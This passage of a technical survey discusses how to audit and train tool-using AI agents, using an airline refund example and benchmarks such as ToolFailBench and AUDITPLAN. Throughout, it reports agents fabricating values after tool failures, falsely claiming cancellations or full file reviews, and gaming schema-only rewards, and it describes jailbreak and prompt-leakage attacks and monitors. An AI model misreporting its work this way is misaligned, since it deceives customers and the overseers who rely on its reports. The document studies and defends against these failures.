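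Judges are more dependable on simple questions. In *PluginEval* (2026), a function-calling benchmark, reviewers confirmed every missing or unnecessary call the judge reported. They confirmed 88 to 93 percent of the wrong parameters it reported, the kind of error that would make an agent refund the wrong reservation.

A faulty reference can cause both programs and model judges to give wrong verdicts. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 verdicts from four benchmarks, and the experts judged 92 of them wrong. The error rates were 9.8 and 20.0 percent for the two benchmarks scored mainly by programs, and 13.5 and 30.5 percent for the two scored by models. In one case, a customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent made every tool call correctly, left the database in the right final state, and correctly answered $708. The program failed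 the run because its reference figure, $1,628, included the cancelled flights. References can be much more reliable, and reviewers of *PluginEval* found about 96 to 97 percent of a sample valid, but an auditor has to check a sample to know how reliable a benchmark's references are.

Vaghasiya and colleagues propose running the programs first and using a judge only for what the programs can't test. The judge can't overturn a failed program check, so a polite message can't make up for a missing refund. The method matched expert verdicts in 401 of 420 cases, and all 19 errors were runs that it failed and the experts passed. For refunds, wrongly failing a run is safer than wrongly passing one, but these results come from the method's designers, who used their own benchmark.

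The airline would still need people to review some runs, including ones that passed, because the checks can't catch violations of a rule that nobody wrote. In the audit of the four benchmarks, expert review took about 10.8 minutes per run. At that rate, reviewing 100 cancellations would take about 18 hours.

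## How tool-using models fail and how each failure shows

An audit may show that a run broke a rule or gave a wrong answer, but to fix the agent, a developer also needs to know where it went wrong. The record often shows this. The table lists six failures in the airline example, each with a different sign in the record.

| Failure | What the trace shows | What the agent tells the customer |
|---|---|---|
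| Skipped call | `Get-Resv` runs, but `No-Flown` does not | "You haven't flown any part of this trip, so you can cancel." |
| Ignored result | `Hours-Diff` returns 26 | "You booked within the last 24 hours, so you can cancel." |
| Added details | `Refund-Resv` returns "accepted" | "Your $240 will arrive by 9 June." |
| Unusable result reported as a value | `Get-Resv` returns the status "ok" and the amount "[REDACTED]" | "You paid $240." |
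| False claim of success | `Cancel-Resv` returns "request received", but RES123 stays active | "RES123 is cancelled." |
| Unneeded call | `Get-Resv` runs after the customer asks what "nonstop" means | A correct definition |

One run can contain several of these failures. An agent that never calls `Cancel-Resv` and then reports a cancellation has both skipped a call and falsely claimed success.

### Checks on calls and their results

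A program can find a skipped call by comparing the trace with the calls the request requires. In the first row, `No-Flown` is absent, so the run fails. But the same check would pass a run in which the agent called `No-Flown`, received false and cancelled anyway.

To catch an ignored result, the program has to compare the message with what the tool returned. "Within the last 24 hours" contradicts the 26 from `Hours-Diff`. The program also has to apply the 24-hour rule itself, because comparing values alone would not catch "You booked 26 hours ago, so you can cancel", where the number is right but the conclusion is wrong.

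A grounding check can catch added details, such as an arrival date that `Refund-Resv` didn't return. However, a check that searches all the results together would pass this message, because 9 June appears in the result of `Get-Resv` as the date of the customer's flight to Miami. The program needs to compare each value with the specific result it should come from.

To catch unneeded calls, the developer can list the tools that each type of request may use. A question about the word "nonstop" needs none, so any lookup fails the check. The list wouldn't catch an agent that looks up RES118 while cancelling RES123, because cancellations need `Get-Resv`. An unneeded cancellation does far more damage than an unneeded lookup, which wastes time and gives the model personal data it has no use for.

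### ToolFailBench

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measures these four failures with 1,000 questions, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In each field, 150 questions require a tool, and 50 are controls that the model should answer directly even though tools are available. The tools are simulated. When a question requires one, the prepared result contradicts a value the model may have learned in training. For example, a finance tool might return an unfamiliar share price, so an answer with the familiar price can't have come from the tool.

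The model first decides whether to call a tool. If it does, the harness supplies the prepared result, and the model must then answer without further calls. A program and two language models each label the response, and the majority label is used. For questions that require a tool, the labels are Tool-Skip, Result-Ignore, Output-Fabrication (the model adds invented details) and correct. For controls, they are Unnecessary-Tool-Use, wrong answer and correct.

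Soni's main comparison covers 19 models, seven of which appear below. The first four columns are percentages of the 750 questions that require a tool, and the last two are percentages of the 250 controls.

| Model | Correct tool use | Skipped | Ignored | Added details | Controls: unneeded call | Controls: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 98.8 |
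| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 97.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.0 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.3 | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 | 0.0 |

Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-Mini used tools correctly about equally often, but they failed in different ways. Almost all of Qwen3.6-27B's failures were skipped calls, which an auditor can see from the trace alone. GPT-5.4-Mini ignored a tool's result or added to it in 6.7 percent of the tasks, compared with 0.8 percent for Qwen3.6-27B. An auditor can find these failures only by comparing the answer with the result.

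The difference is larger on the controls, where Llama-3.1-70B handled 8.9 percent correctly and Qwen2.5-72B handled 98.0 percent, although the two models are about the same size. Soni calls Llama's pattern "Always-Call" and attributes it to the model family and its training. The name is a little too strong, because Llama-3.1-70B made no valid call on 24 percent of the questions that needed one.

The labels are reasonably consistent, with a chance-corrected three-way agreement of 0.69. The program alone gave a lower average for correct use than majority vote did (71.1 percent versus 75.0 percent), partly because it looked for exact wording and rejected some faithful paraphrases. By the program's count, the median model among the 17 without the Always-Call pattern ignored 12.2 percent of results in finance but 0.7 percent in cybersecurity, so an airline can't assume that either figure applies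 to reservations.

ToolFailBench always treats the tool's output as correct. In real use, a surprising share price could mean that the tool is broken, and an answer that included a warning might be more useful than one that only repeated the price. Each question also involves a single exchange, so the benchmark doesn't measure errors that build up over a long task. None of the 19 models is a current flagship, and the rates apply only to the versions Soni tested.

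### Results with no usable value

A tool can also run without returning what the agent needs. In one *SilentProbe* run by Li and colleagues, a search returned nothing, and the agent answered that "5 to 7 million engineers" work at US companies. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that measures what models tell users in this situation.

Its 1,024 items cover 16 fictional company systems, including banking, flights and medical results. Each query asks for an exact value that only the tool could supply, such as an account balance. The harness forces the model to call the tool and returns a prepared, unusable result. Calling the tool again returns the same result, so the only correct response is to report the failure.

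A judge model assigns each response one of four labels. An honest report withholds the value and gives the real reason. An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason, such as having no access to account balances when there is a tool for looking them up. A hedged response gives a value with a warning, and a fabrication gives one without. Sethi and colleagues call fabrications and unfaithful refusals "dishonest", a term that describes the message and doesn't require intent to deceive.

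The main analysis uses 688 of the items. It excludes the other 336 because their queries ask for something outside the tool's declared purpose, so a refusal that cites the tool's limits would be true. But the judge often labelled such refusals unfaithful. A human annotator reviewed ten of those labels and confirmed none.

The main model was gemini-2.5-flash, with a deployment prompt that instructs it to base its answer on the tool's value. It responded dishonestly to 97 of the 688 items (14.10 percent, 95 percent confidence interval 8 to 21 percent), and all but one of those responses were fabrications. The rate depended heavily on the type of failure.

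| Failure type | What the tool returns | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted | Status "ok", with a placeholder for the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | Status "ok", with unreadable text for the value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Stale | Status "ok", with outdated or unavailable data | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Wrong schema | Status "ok", without the field needed | 11.6% | 14.0% |
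| Empty | Status "ok", with no data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Truncated | Status "ok", cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | Status "error" | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Status "error" | 1.2% | 0.0% |

With the deployment prompt, the model honestly reported every failure that was signalled. When the status was "ok", the model had to infer the failure from the data, and its rate of dishonest reports reached 45.3 percent. The overall rate of 14.10 percent is an average across eight equally common failure types, so it doesn't estimate how often an agent in real use would mislead its users.

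The 45.3 percent figure also needs careful reading because a response that repeats a placeholder as if it were the answer, such as "The current balance is [REDACTED]", counts as a fabrication, just like an invented balance of $4,182.30. A customer would notice the placeholder but might believe the invented balance, and the rates by failure type don't separate the two.

The prompt also affected the rate. Without the instruction to rely on the tool, the overall rate was 10.17 percent. With the standard prompt from CrewAI, an agent-building framework, it was 24.67 percent, although that test used a different procedure and more responses. Sethi and colleagues examined the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none specified what to do when a tool fails.

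These results come mostly from one model with stub tools, which return fixed responses and don't reproduce the mix of failures in a real system. The judge, gemini-2.5-pro, belongs to the same family as the main model and may favour its style. In a check of only 30 responses, it agreed with a single human annotator on 94.4 percent of those in scope. Three other models, gemini-2.5-flash-lite and two sizes of gpt-oss, also fabricated more with the deployment prompt than with the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points. All four models are older, so the contrast between signalled and unsignalled failures is more informative than the rates.

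### Why a status line reduces fabrication

Sethi and colleagues then added a short instruction to the deployment prompt that required the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before its answer. The instruction listed errors, empty or null results, redacted placeholders, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape as failures. The rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.10 percent to 0.87 percent (6 of 688). In an item-by-item comparison, 92 responses improved and 1 got worse.

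Two other instructions told the model to verify the result but gave it no explicit way to report a failure. The rate was 4.51 percent when the instruction to verify replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, and 6.54 percent when the prompt contained both. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the named failure state is the deciding factor. If a prompt only demands an answer based on the tool's value, the model has no approved response when there is no value. The `cannot_proceed` options in the cancellation schema address the same problem for plans.

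That explanation is plausible, but the status instruction also lists most of the failure types in the benchmark and makes the model state a status before it writes the answer. The published comparisons don't test these features separately, so either could account for part of the improvement.

The instruction also helped in three existing frameworks, though by less. On held-out domains, it reduced the rate from 28.29 to 6.09 percent with CrewAI's prompt. On the full set, it reduced the rate from 13.41 to 3.56 percent with LlamaIndex's prompt and from 12.06 to 5.81 percent with smolagents' prompt.

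Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, found a similar pattern in 3,600 human-labelled responses from six models, all given after a required tool had failed. The models falsely reported success in 22.8 percent of responses with a baseline prompt, 9.3 percent with an instruction to be transparent, and 0.8 percent with a structured "evidence contract". Useful responses rose from 74.9 percent with the baseline prompt to 98.8 percent with the contract, so the models didn't reduce false reports by becoming unhelpful.

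### What the status line does not certify

A harness can check the status line with a text search and withhold the answer if the line reads FAILED. In four sets of responses, the judge rated at least 99.69 percent of those with a FAILED line as honest. Between 45.8 and 49.1 percent of responses without a status line contained fabrications, so the harness should treat a missing line as a failure too.

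A FAILED line means only that the model classed the retrieval as failed. Sethi and colleagues saw responses with a correct FAILED line followed by a false explanation, such as an invented restriction. An OK line is also just the model's statement, and doesn't prove that the value below it matches the tool's result. Because every result in the benchmark was unusable, a model that always wrote FAILED would have gotten every status line right. The scores therefore don't show how often the instruction leads a model to reject good data.

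The harness can check the result itself instead of relying on the model's judgement. If the postcondition of `Get-Resv` requires the amount paid to be a positive number, "[REDACTED]" fails, and the harness can change the status to "error" before the model sees the result. Sethi and colleagues suggest changing the status this way as future work. This check would not catch a stale amount, which is still a positive number, unless the result also included a date the harness could test.

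Incomplete data is equally hard to detect. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made a tool fail during each task. Across 2,100 runs, the agents gave a correct answer in 45.6 percent, admitted failure or gave no result in 37.1 percent, and stated a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3 percent. The share of wrong or unsupported answers rose to 38.3 percent when the tool returned plausible but incomplete or altered data. In one case, an agent received half of the rows and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The true total was $48,750.

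The agents rarely questioned partial or malformed results, a failure Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion". In 91 percent of runs with such results, they repeated the faulty call at most once. Agents fabricated less often after explicit errors, but they still gave wrong or unsupported answers in 15.3 percent of runs after a permission error. This may be because they could look for substitute data elsewhere, whereas each query in Sethi and colleagues' benchmark had only one source.

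Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor in which a stronger model supervises the agent's recovery and programs check the agent's final answer. The programs check that the answer's main values appear in the tool results and recompute totals from the retrieved rows. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent, and correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent. But recomputing a total can't reveal the missing revenue, because $32,000 is the correct sum of the retrieved rows. To detect the gap, the program would also need the expected number of rows from another source.

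### Failures drawn from production reports

Simulated faults in benchmarks may not represent the problems that developers face, so *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) bases its faults on bug reports from agent software and on earlier studies. It alters 199 tasks from five benchmarks in 22 ways, producing 3,522 altered tasks. The table groups the alterations and gives the approximate loss of accuracy across 21 models.

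| What changes | Variants | Example from a bug report | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the model reads | Typos, or rewording of the request, a tool description or a parameter description | A typo in a request led the model to name a tool that did not exist, and the software crashed | Under 5 points |
| Tools on offer | Five kinds of duplicate tool name, or extra tools that resemble the right one | Two servers offered tools with the same name, and the software hung | Mostly 10 to 20 points |
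| Information for choosing a tool | Six combinations of misleading names with stated costs or response times | A search with a misleading filter description returned every record | About 40 points |
| First response from the tool | Timeout, rate limit, login error, server error, malformed data or schema error | A missing credential caused a login error without a clear warning | About 30 points |

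Misleading information about tools caused the largest loss. When a user asked for the cheapest option, models often chose a tool whose name suggested a low price, although its description listed a higher one. The trace then shows a missing call to the right tool and an unneeded call to the wrong one. Larger models didn't reliably do better, but the open models had at most 32 billion parameters and the only closed one was o4-mini, so the results don't show how current flagship models would perform.

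The bug reports show that a problem occurred at least once, but not how common it is. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that four of the 22 types have no exactly matching report. Some reports describe faults in the software around the model. In one, a program that serves models returned malformed JSON, and the agent framework silently dropped the tool call. An auditor who saw only the executed calls would blame the model for skipping this one, and would need the model's raw output to find the real cause.

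The scoring of tool errors also differs from what an airline would want. After a simulated error, a model passes only if it makes the correct call on its next turn. For one small model, 47 percent of the 808 failures after an error were plain-text responses, often advising the user to try again later. Sethi and colleagues could count some of those as honest reports. If `Refund-Resv` times out, an immediate retry can be dangerous because the payment may have gone through before the connection failed, so the agent should check the refund's status first.

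### Claims of success without a change of state

A tool that fails visibly leaves an error in the trace. The trace may show no error when an agent falsely claims to have changed something, so the most direct check is to read the database.

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) applied this idea to 9,876 published runs by eight models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. The final state was wrong in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of these (36 percent of the failures and about 6 percent of all runs) the agent's last message claimed success. The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to use its written reasoning to justify the claim instead of checking the database.

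Advani identified claims of success by searching the last message for phrases such as "has been processed", and human reviewers agreed with 91.5 percent of 200 sampled labels. The method can still count a true statement as false success, for example when an agent fails a task by cancelling only one of two reservations but accurately reports that one cancellation.

False success accounted for 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. This difference suggests that independent checks may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only setting with such checks and also differed from the others in other ways.

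Model judges were poor at finding these cases. Advani scored each judge by the probability that it would rate a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, where 0.5 is chance. None of the five judge models exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to accept confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If staff could review a tenth of the runs, the classifier would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. The classifier can help decide which runs to review first but shouldn't replace the database check.

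Some false claims can't be detected by checking a database. If an agent claims to have read every file in a folder, the files look the same whether or not it did, so the auditor has to compare the claim with the trace. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for some of the newest models. The agents reviewed collections of files in five tasks, including a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. A program counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it appeared in a tool result.

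The table gives the percentage of runs in each category for the eight commercial models, each running in its maker's own software. Each model completed 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which completed 40 runs and refused three of the tasks.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Did not mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
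| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 15 | 30 | 55 |

When four open-weight models are included, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9 percent of runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Whenever Claude Opus 5 failed to mention a gap, it also claimed a full review, while Grok-4.6 seldom claimed a full review but left most gaps unmentioned. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that touched every file.

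A program measured the coverage, and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, classified only the report's claims about it. The measure is generous, since an agent that saw one line of each file counts as having touched them all. Smyth and colleagues studied long reviews, where an agent is prone to stop early, so the rates they found don't predict how often the same models would falsely report a cancellation.

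### Choosing a check for each failure

| Failure | Visible sign | Suitable check | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped call | A required tool is missing from the trace | Compare the trace with the calls the request requires | The harness may have dropped a call that the model made |
| Ignored result | The message or next action contradicts a result | Apply the rule to the recorded result | The result itself may be wrong |
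| Added details | The message contains a value that its tool did not return | Match each value to the result it should come from | Claims without values, such as "the airline waived the fee" |
| Unusable result reported as a value | A value follows an empty, redacted or unreadable result | Test the result's postcondition and require a status line | Old or incomplete data in the right format |
| False claim of success | The message reports a change or a review that the records do not show | Compare the database before and after, and check claims about reading against the trace | Changes in systems that the auditor cannot read, and files that the agent only skimmed |
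| Unneeded call | A tool runs that the request did not need | List the tools allowed for each type of request | Excessive use of an allowed tool |

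## Training models to produce plans and tool calls that can be checked

A monitor can block a flight cancellation if the model hasn't checked whether the flight was already flown, but the model may propose the same bad call in the next conversation. A developer who can change the model's weights can use the same verifiers to make such calls rarer. The developer usually starts by collecting example runs whose calls a program has executed and checked, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce them. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own plans and calls, a verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

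### Building examples from executed calls

A language model can write thousands of training conversations about cancelling flights, but some will contain invented tools or results that no tool would return. APIGen, a 2024 pipeline, filters its examples with format, execution and semantic checks, according to *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In the flight conversations, a format check would reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and an execution check would reject a lookup of a reservation that isn't in the database. A semantic check would reject a refund for reservation RES118 in a conversation about RES123.

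Later pipelines differ mainly in where the calls run. *Beyond Quantity* (2026) describes several from 2025. A newer version of APIGen drafts a blueprint for each conversation before validating it, TOUCAN runs its calls on real Model Context Protocol servers, and Simia uses a reasoning model to simulate the tools. Real execution limits the developer to systems available for practice, while a simulation can fail to reflect earlier changes. For example, a simulated `Get-Resv` might report RES123 as active just after `Cancel-Resv` succeeded.

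Several pipelines from 2026 run tool calls first and write the user's request afterwards. The one in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts tools by function, searches for chains in which each call can use earlier results, executes the chains and validates them. It then writes a task that the chain would complete. *Firefly* (2026) applies the same idea to live services. A strong model explores combinations of related tools, and the pipeline writes tasks based on what the tools returned. It produced 5,144 tasks covering 993 tools. Because live services change, *Firefly* also saves the results and replays them during training.

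*Firefly* describes its labels as correct by construction. They are correct in that the calls ran and returned the recorded results, but a model still has to write a request that fits those calls. Gurram found that automatic generators can pair a request with calls that contradict it. In *RODS* (2026), which executes its calls in a sandbox, a second language model compares the request with the calls and rejects mismatches.

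The largest of these datasets comes from *Davinci-Tool* (2026), with 30,395 verified runs. Each example includes a restorable state, the trace, the outcome and a verifier for that outcome, so developers can use the data for both fine-tuning and later scoring. Its developers report that the resulting 30-billion-parameter model scored 88.2 on τ²-bench, compared with 52.4 for the model it started from, and beat a model sixteen times its size. These scores do not show whether the model complied with policy, since He and colleagues found runs on that benchmark that broke the airline's policy and still received full credit.

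The same gap can affect the training data. If an example skips `No-Flown` and cancels RES123, every call may still execute without error and the database may end in the expected state. A developer should therefore also run the policy rules on each example. The training set should also include runs that end in a refusal, such as a request to cancel a booking made 26 hours ago, and runs in which a tool fails. If every example ends in a successful cancellation, the data doesn't show the model when to stop.

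### Fine-tuning on the examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model a request u and adjusts its weights so that the example output x becomes more probable. The training minimises

−log π(x | u)

averaged over the examples, where π is the probability that the model assigns to the output. If x contains a plan followed by an answer or a tool call, the model learns to generate them in that order.

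A modest number of examples can teach a model a format. Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal (2026), in *AUDITPLAN*, fine-tuned small models on 1,500 prompts, each paired with a short structured plan and an answer. Before training, none of the outputs contained a valid plan, because the models had never seen the format. After training, 97.9 percent of outputs from a 1.5-billion-parameter model contained one, compared with only 64.0 percent from a 3-billion-parameter model, so a larger model does not always learn the format more easily.

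Fine-tuning does not weight errors in identifiers and amounts by the harm they can do. The loss is summed over all the tokens in an example, so one wrong digit in a reservation number may add no more to it than an unusual word in the explanation, even though the wrong digit can send a refund to another customer. The model also learns only from runs that someone else selected, so it gets no feedback on its own mistakes. Reinforcement learning scores complete outputs that the model generated, so the model can lose the whole reward over one wrong digit.

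### Group-relative policy optimisation

The papers below mostly use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from 2024 that its inventors developed for mathematical reasoning. The training software samples K outputs for the same prompt, and a verifier gives each a reward R. The software then converts the rewards into advantages, which measure how each output compares with the rest of its group:

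Âₖ = (Rₖ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose the model writes four plans for cancelling RES123, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 to the only plan that includes the flown check and 0 to the others. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the good plan has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. If all four plans pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

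Two further terms keep the changes small. With ρₖ as the new probability of output k divided by its probability when the software sampled it, the training maximises the average of

min(ρₖ Âₖ, clip(ρₖ, 1 − c, 1 + c) Âₖ) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The clip removes any incentive to move ρₖ further once it has passed the limit in the rewarded direction. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalized. Jampani and colleagues used groups of 8 with c = 0.2 and β = 0.04.

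An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to estimate the reward that each prompt should earn. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. The drawback is that GRPO encourages the least bad plan even when every plan in the group is bad, because an advantage only compares plans within the group. How the reward ranks partial failures therefore matters.

### Rewards for form and rewards for content

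A schema validator is the easiest verifier to turn into a reward, and the easiest to satisfy without doing the task. The following plan is valid under the cancellation schema:

```json
{
  "reasoning": "",
  "reservation_id": null,
  "decision": "proceed",
  "steps": []
}
```

It would earn the full reward from a validator, and so would a complete plan for an invented reservation, RES999. Once every plan in a group is valid, a reward based only on the schema gives them all an advantage of zero, so training does not favour the right reservation over the wrong one.

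Three papers combine rewards for form with rewards for content, in different ways.

| Paper | Reward for form | Reward for content | Faulty output that can still score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SO-Bench* | A small penalty for invalid JSON, and a 20 percent cut for breaking the schema | The squared share of correct fields | Correct fields plus invented optional ones |
| *RL-Struct* | Most of the total, for valid JSON with the required keys | Overlap with a reference text | All the keys, with empty or invented values |
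| Drift recovery | Eight structural checks | The score of a model judge | A wrong answer that the judge accepts |

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, trained a model to extract information from images, such as a menu or a receipt, into a given schema. If m is the share of expected fields that the output gets right, the reward is

R = α · m², with α = 1 if the output fits the schema and 0.8 if it does not

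Output that isn't valid JSON scores −0.1. An output with 70 percent of the fields right scores 0.49 if it fits the schema and 0.39 if it doesn't. The formula multiplies form by content, so an output with no correct fields scores 0, however well formed it is.

As Feng and colleagues acknowledge, the share m counts only how many expected fields the output contains and ignores anything extra. If a receipt shows no tip but the schema has an optional field for one, a model that invents a $5 tip keeps its full reward. Similarly, an airline plan with all the right steps and an additional refund would keep its full reward.

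Reinforcement learning with this reward improved form much more than content. The share of outputs that fitted the schema rose from 58.7 to 72.0 percent, but the share of correct fields rose only from 45.6 to 47.1 percent. Fine-tuning on the same 14,000 examples did better, reaching 81.3 and 54.9 percent. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model, with 3 billion parameters, had little to learn from its own attempts, whereas the fine-tuning examples came from much stronger models. A reward can select a correct value only if the model sometimes produces it. (They used a related algorithm, mirror descent policy optimisation, in place of GRPO.)

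*RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) adds its rewards together. An output gets 1 point for being valid JSON, 1 point for including every required key, up to 0.4 for Markdown formatting, and up to 0.5 for word overlap with the reference content. It loses 0.01 if its length is wrong. By these formulas, a JSON object with all the required keys but no correct content can earn about 2.4 of a possible 2.9 points.

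That imbalance does less harm under GRPO than it appears to, because any reward shared by all outputs in a group cancels out. Once every output has valid JSON and the right keys, the remaining differences in reward come mostly from content. Hu and Wu report this pattern in training on recipes, where validity rose early and content accuracy rose later. The trained 4-billion-parameter model produced the required structure 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 65.4 percent after fine-tuning. Its content score rose less, from 80.0 to 84.5. Many of the remaining failures were valid JSON with wrong values.

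Constrained decoding produced output with close to perfect structure without any training, though it ran about six times slower in this test. The comparison with other training methods is less reliable, because Hu and Wu report results for a baseline that they also list as missing. If a developer already enforces the schema during generation, rewarding correct structure adds little, and training can focus on getting the values right.

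In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) train a small model to examine another agent's run after that agent has strayed from its task. The small model works backward from the suspected start of the problem. It judges whether each step fits the task, lists any changes the agent made, and marks each change as reversible or irreversible. It then either rolls back the agent's conversation or sends the case to a person. Each stage's output has its own JSON keys, so a program can read it and pass it to the next stage.

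Eight of the reward's nine parts check the output's structure, and the ninth uses a frozen language model to judge the content. For example, the small model might list the cancellation of RES123 as reversible, although the airline has already sold the seat. The keys and types would be right, so only the judge could catch the error. Over many training attempts, the small model could also learn what the judge will accept. A program could check part of the content with less compute by comparing the listed changes with the trace, which already records which tools ran.

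### AUDITPLAN's gated reward

Jampani and colleagues address a different problem, in which the plan and the answer each look acceptable but don't belong together. Their models handle requests that may be attacks. A "jailbreak" tries to obtain harmful help, and a "leakage" attack tries to extract hidden instructions. Before answering, the model writes a plan with four fields:

- `threat` is `benign`, `jailbreak` or `leakage`.
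- `action` is `answer`, `refuse` or `deflect`.
- `constraints` is a short list, such as `no_policy_leak`.
- `trust_boundary` is optional and can state, for example, that system instructions outrank the user's.

The user sees only the answer, while the harness logs the plan. Four simple verifiers check whether the plan parses, whether the threat label matches the dataset's label, whether the action suits that type of request, and whether the answer does what the plan says. The last verifier looks for signs such as "I can't help with that". It can show that the model refused after planning to refuse, but not that the constraints influenced the wording.

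Jampani and colleagues use a gate that grants the main reward for a safe answer only if the plan is also correct. The gate is meant to stop a model from earning most of the reward by refusing everything, even when its plan mislabels a harmless question as a jailbreak. A model could do this under an ordinary reward, which would add up points for a safe answer, a correct plan and so on. The table gives the gate's base rewards and the advantages that GRPO would compute for a group containing one output of each kind.

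| Plan | Answer | Base reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Safe | 2 | 1.49 |
| Malformed | Safe or unsafe | 0 | 0.09 |
| Incorrect | Safe | −0.5 | −0.26 |
| Correct | Unsafe | −2 | −1.31 |

The average reward is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 1.43, so an output with an unreadable plan gets a small positive advantage, while a safe answer with a readable but incorrect plan gets a negative one. An unsafe answer with an incorrect plan isn't in the table, but its base reward is also 0, so it also ranks above a safe answer with an incorrect plan. The constants therefore don't produce the order that Jampani and colleagues describe as intended, which places a safe answer with an incorrect plan second, followed by malformed output and then unsafe behaviour.

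The full reward adds five further, separately weighted terms for safety, leakage, the plan, usefulness and format. These terms could restore the intended order. If two answers are equally safe, but one has a malformed plan and the other has a readable but wrong plan, the wrong plan gets more points for format and perhaps some for its structure. It ranks above the malformed plan if those extra points exceed 0.5. For example, if the wrong plan gets the full format score and half the plan score while the malformed plan gets neither, weights of 0.5 on each term would add 0.75 and reverse the order, but weights of 0.2 would add 0.3 and leave it unchanged. Jampani and colleagues don't report the weights, so the actual order is unknown.

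The flaw's effect also depends on the rest of the group, and it matters most on prompts that the model rarely gets right. If seven of eight outputs are fully correct and one has a malformed plan, the base rewards alone give the malformed one an advantage of about −2.6. But if half the outputs have malformed plans and the other half are safe answers with wrong plans, the malformed ones get an advantage of 1, so training would favour output that nobody can audit. A developer who copies the gate should give malformed plans a lower reward than safe answers with wrong plans.

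### What the gate changed

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 900 test prompts, with 300 jailbreaks, 300 leakage attacks and 300 harmless requests. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Leakage | Harmless requests refused | Valid plans | Plan and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.0 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 26.7 | 1.3 | 10.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |
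| Reward for the answer only | 20.5 | 0.9 | 15.6 | – | – |
| Free-text explanation first | 18.9 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| Plan, rewards added up | 24.0 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| Plan, gated reward | 11.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 82.8 | 80.1 |

(For the free-text explanations, the last two columns measure whether a program could reliably extract an action from the text and whether the answer matched it.)

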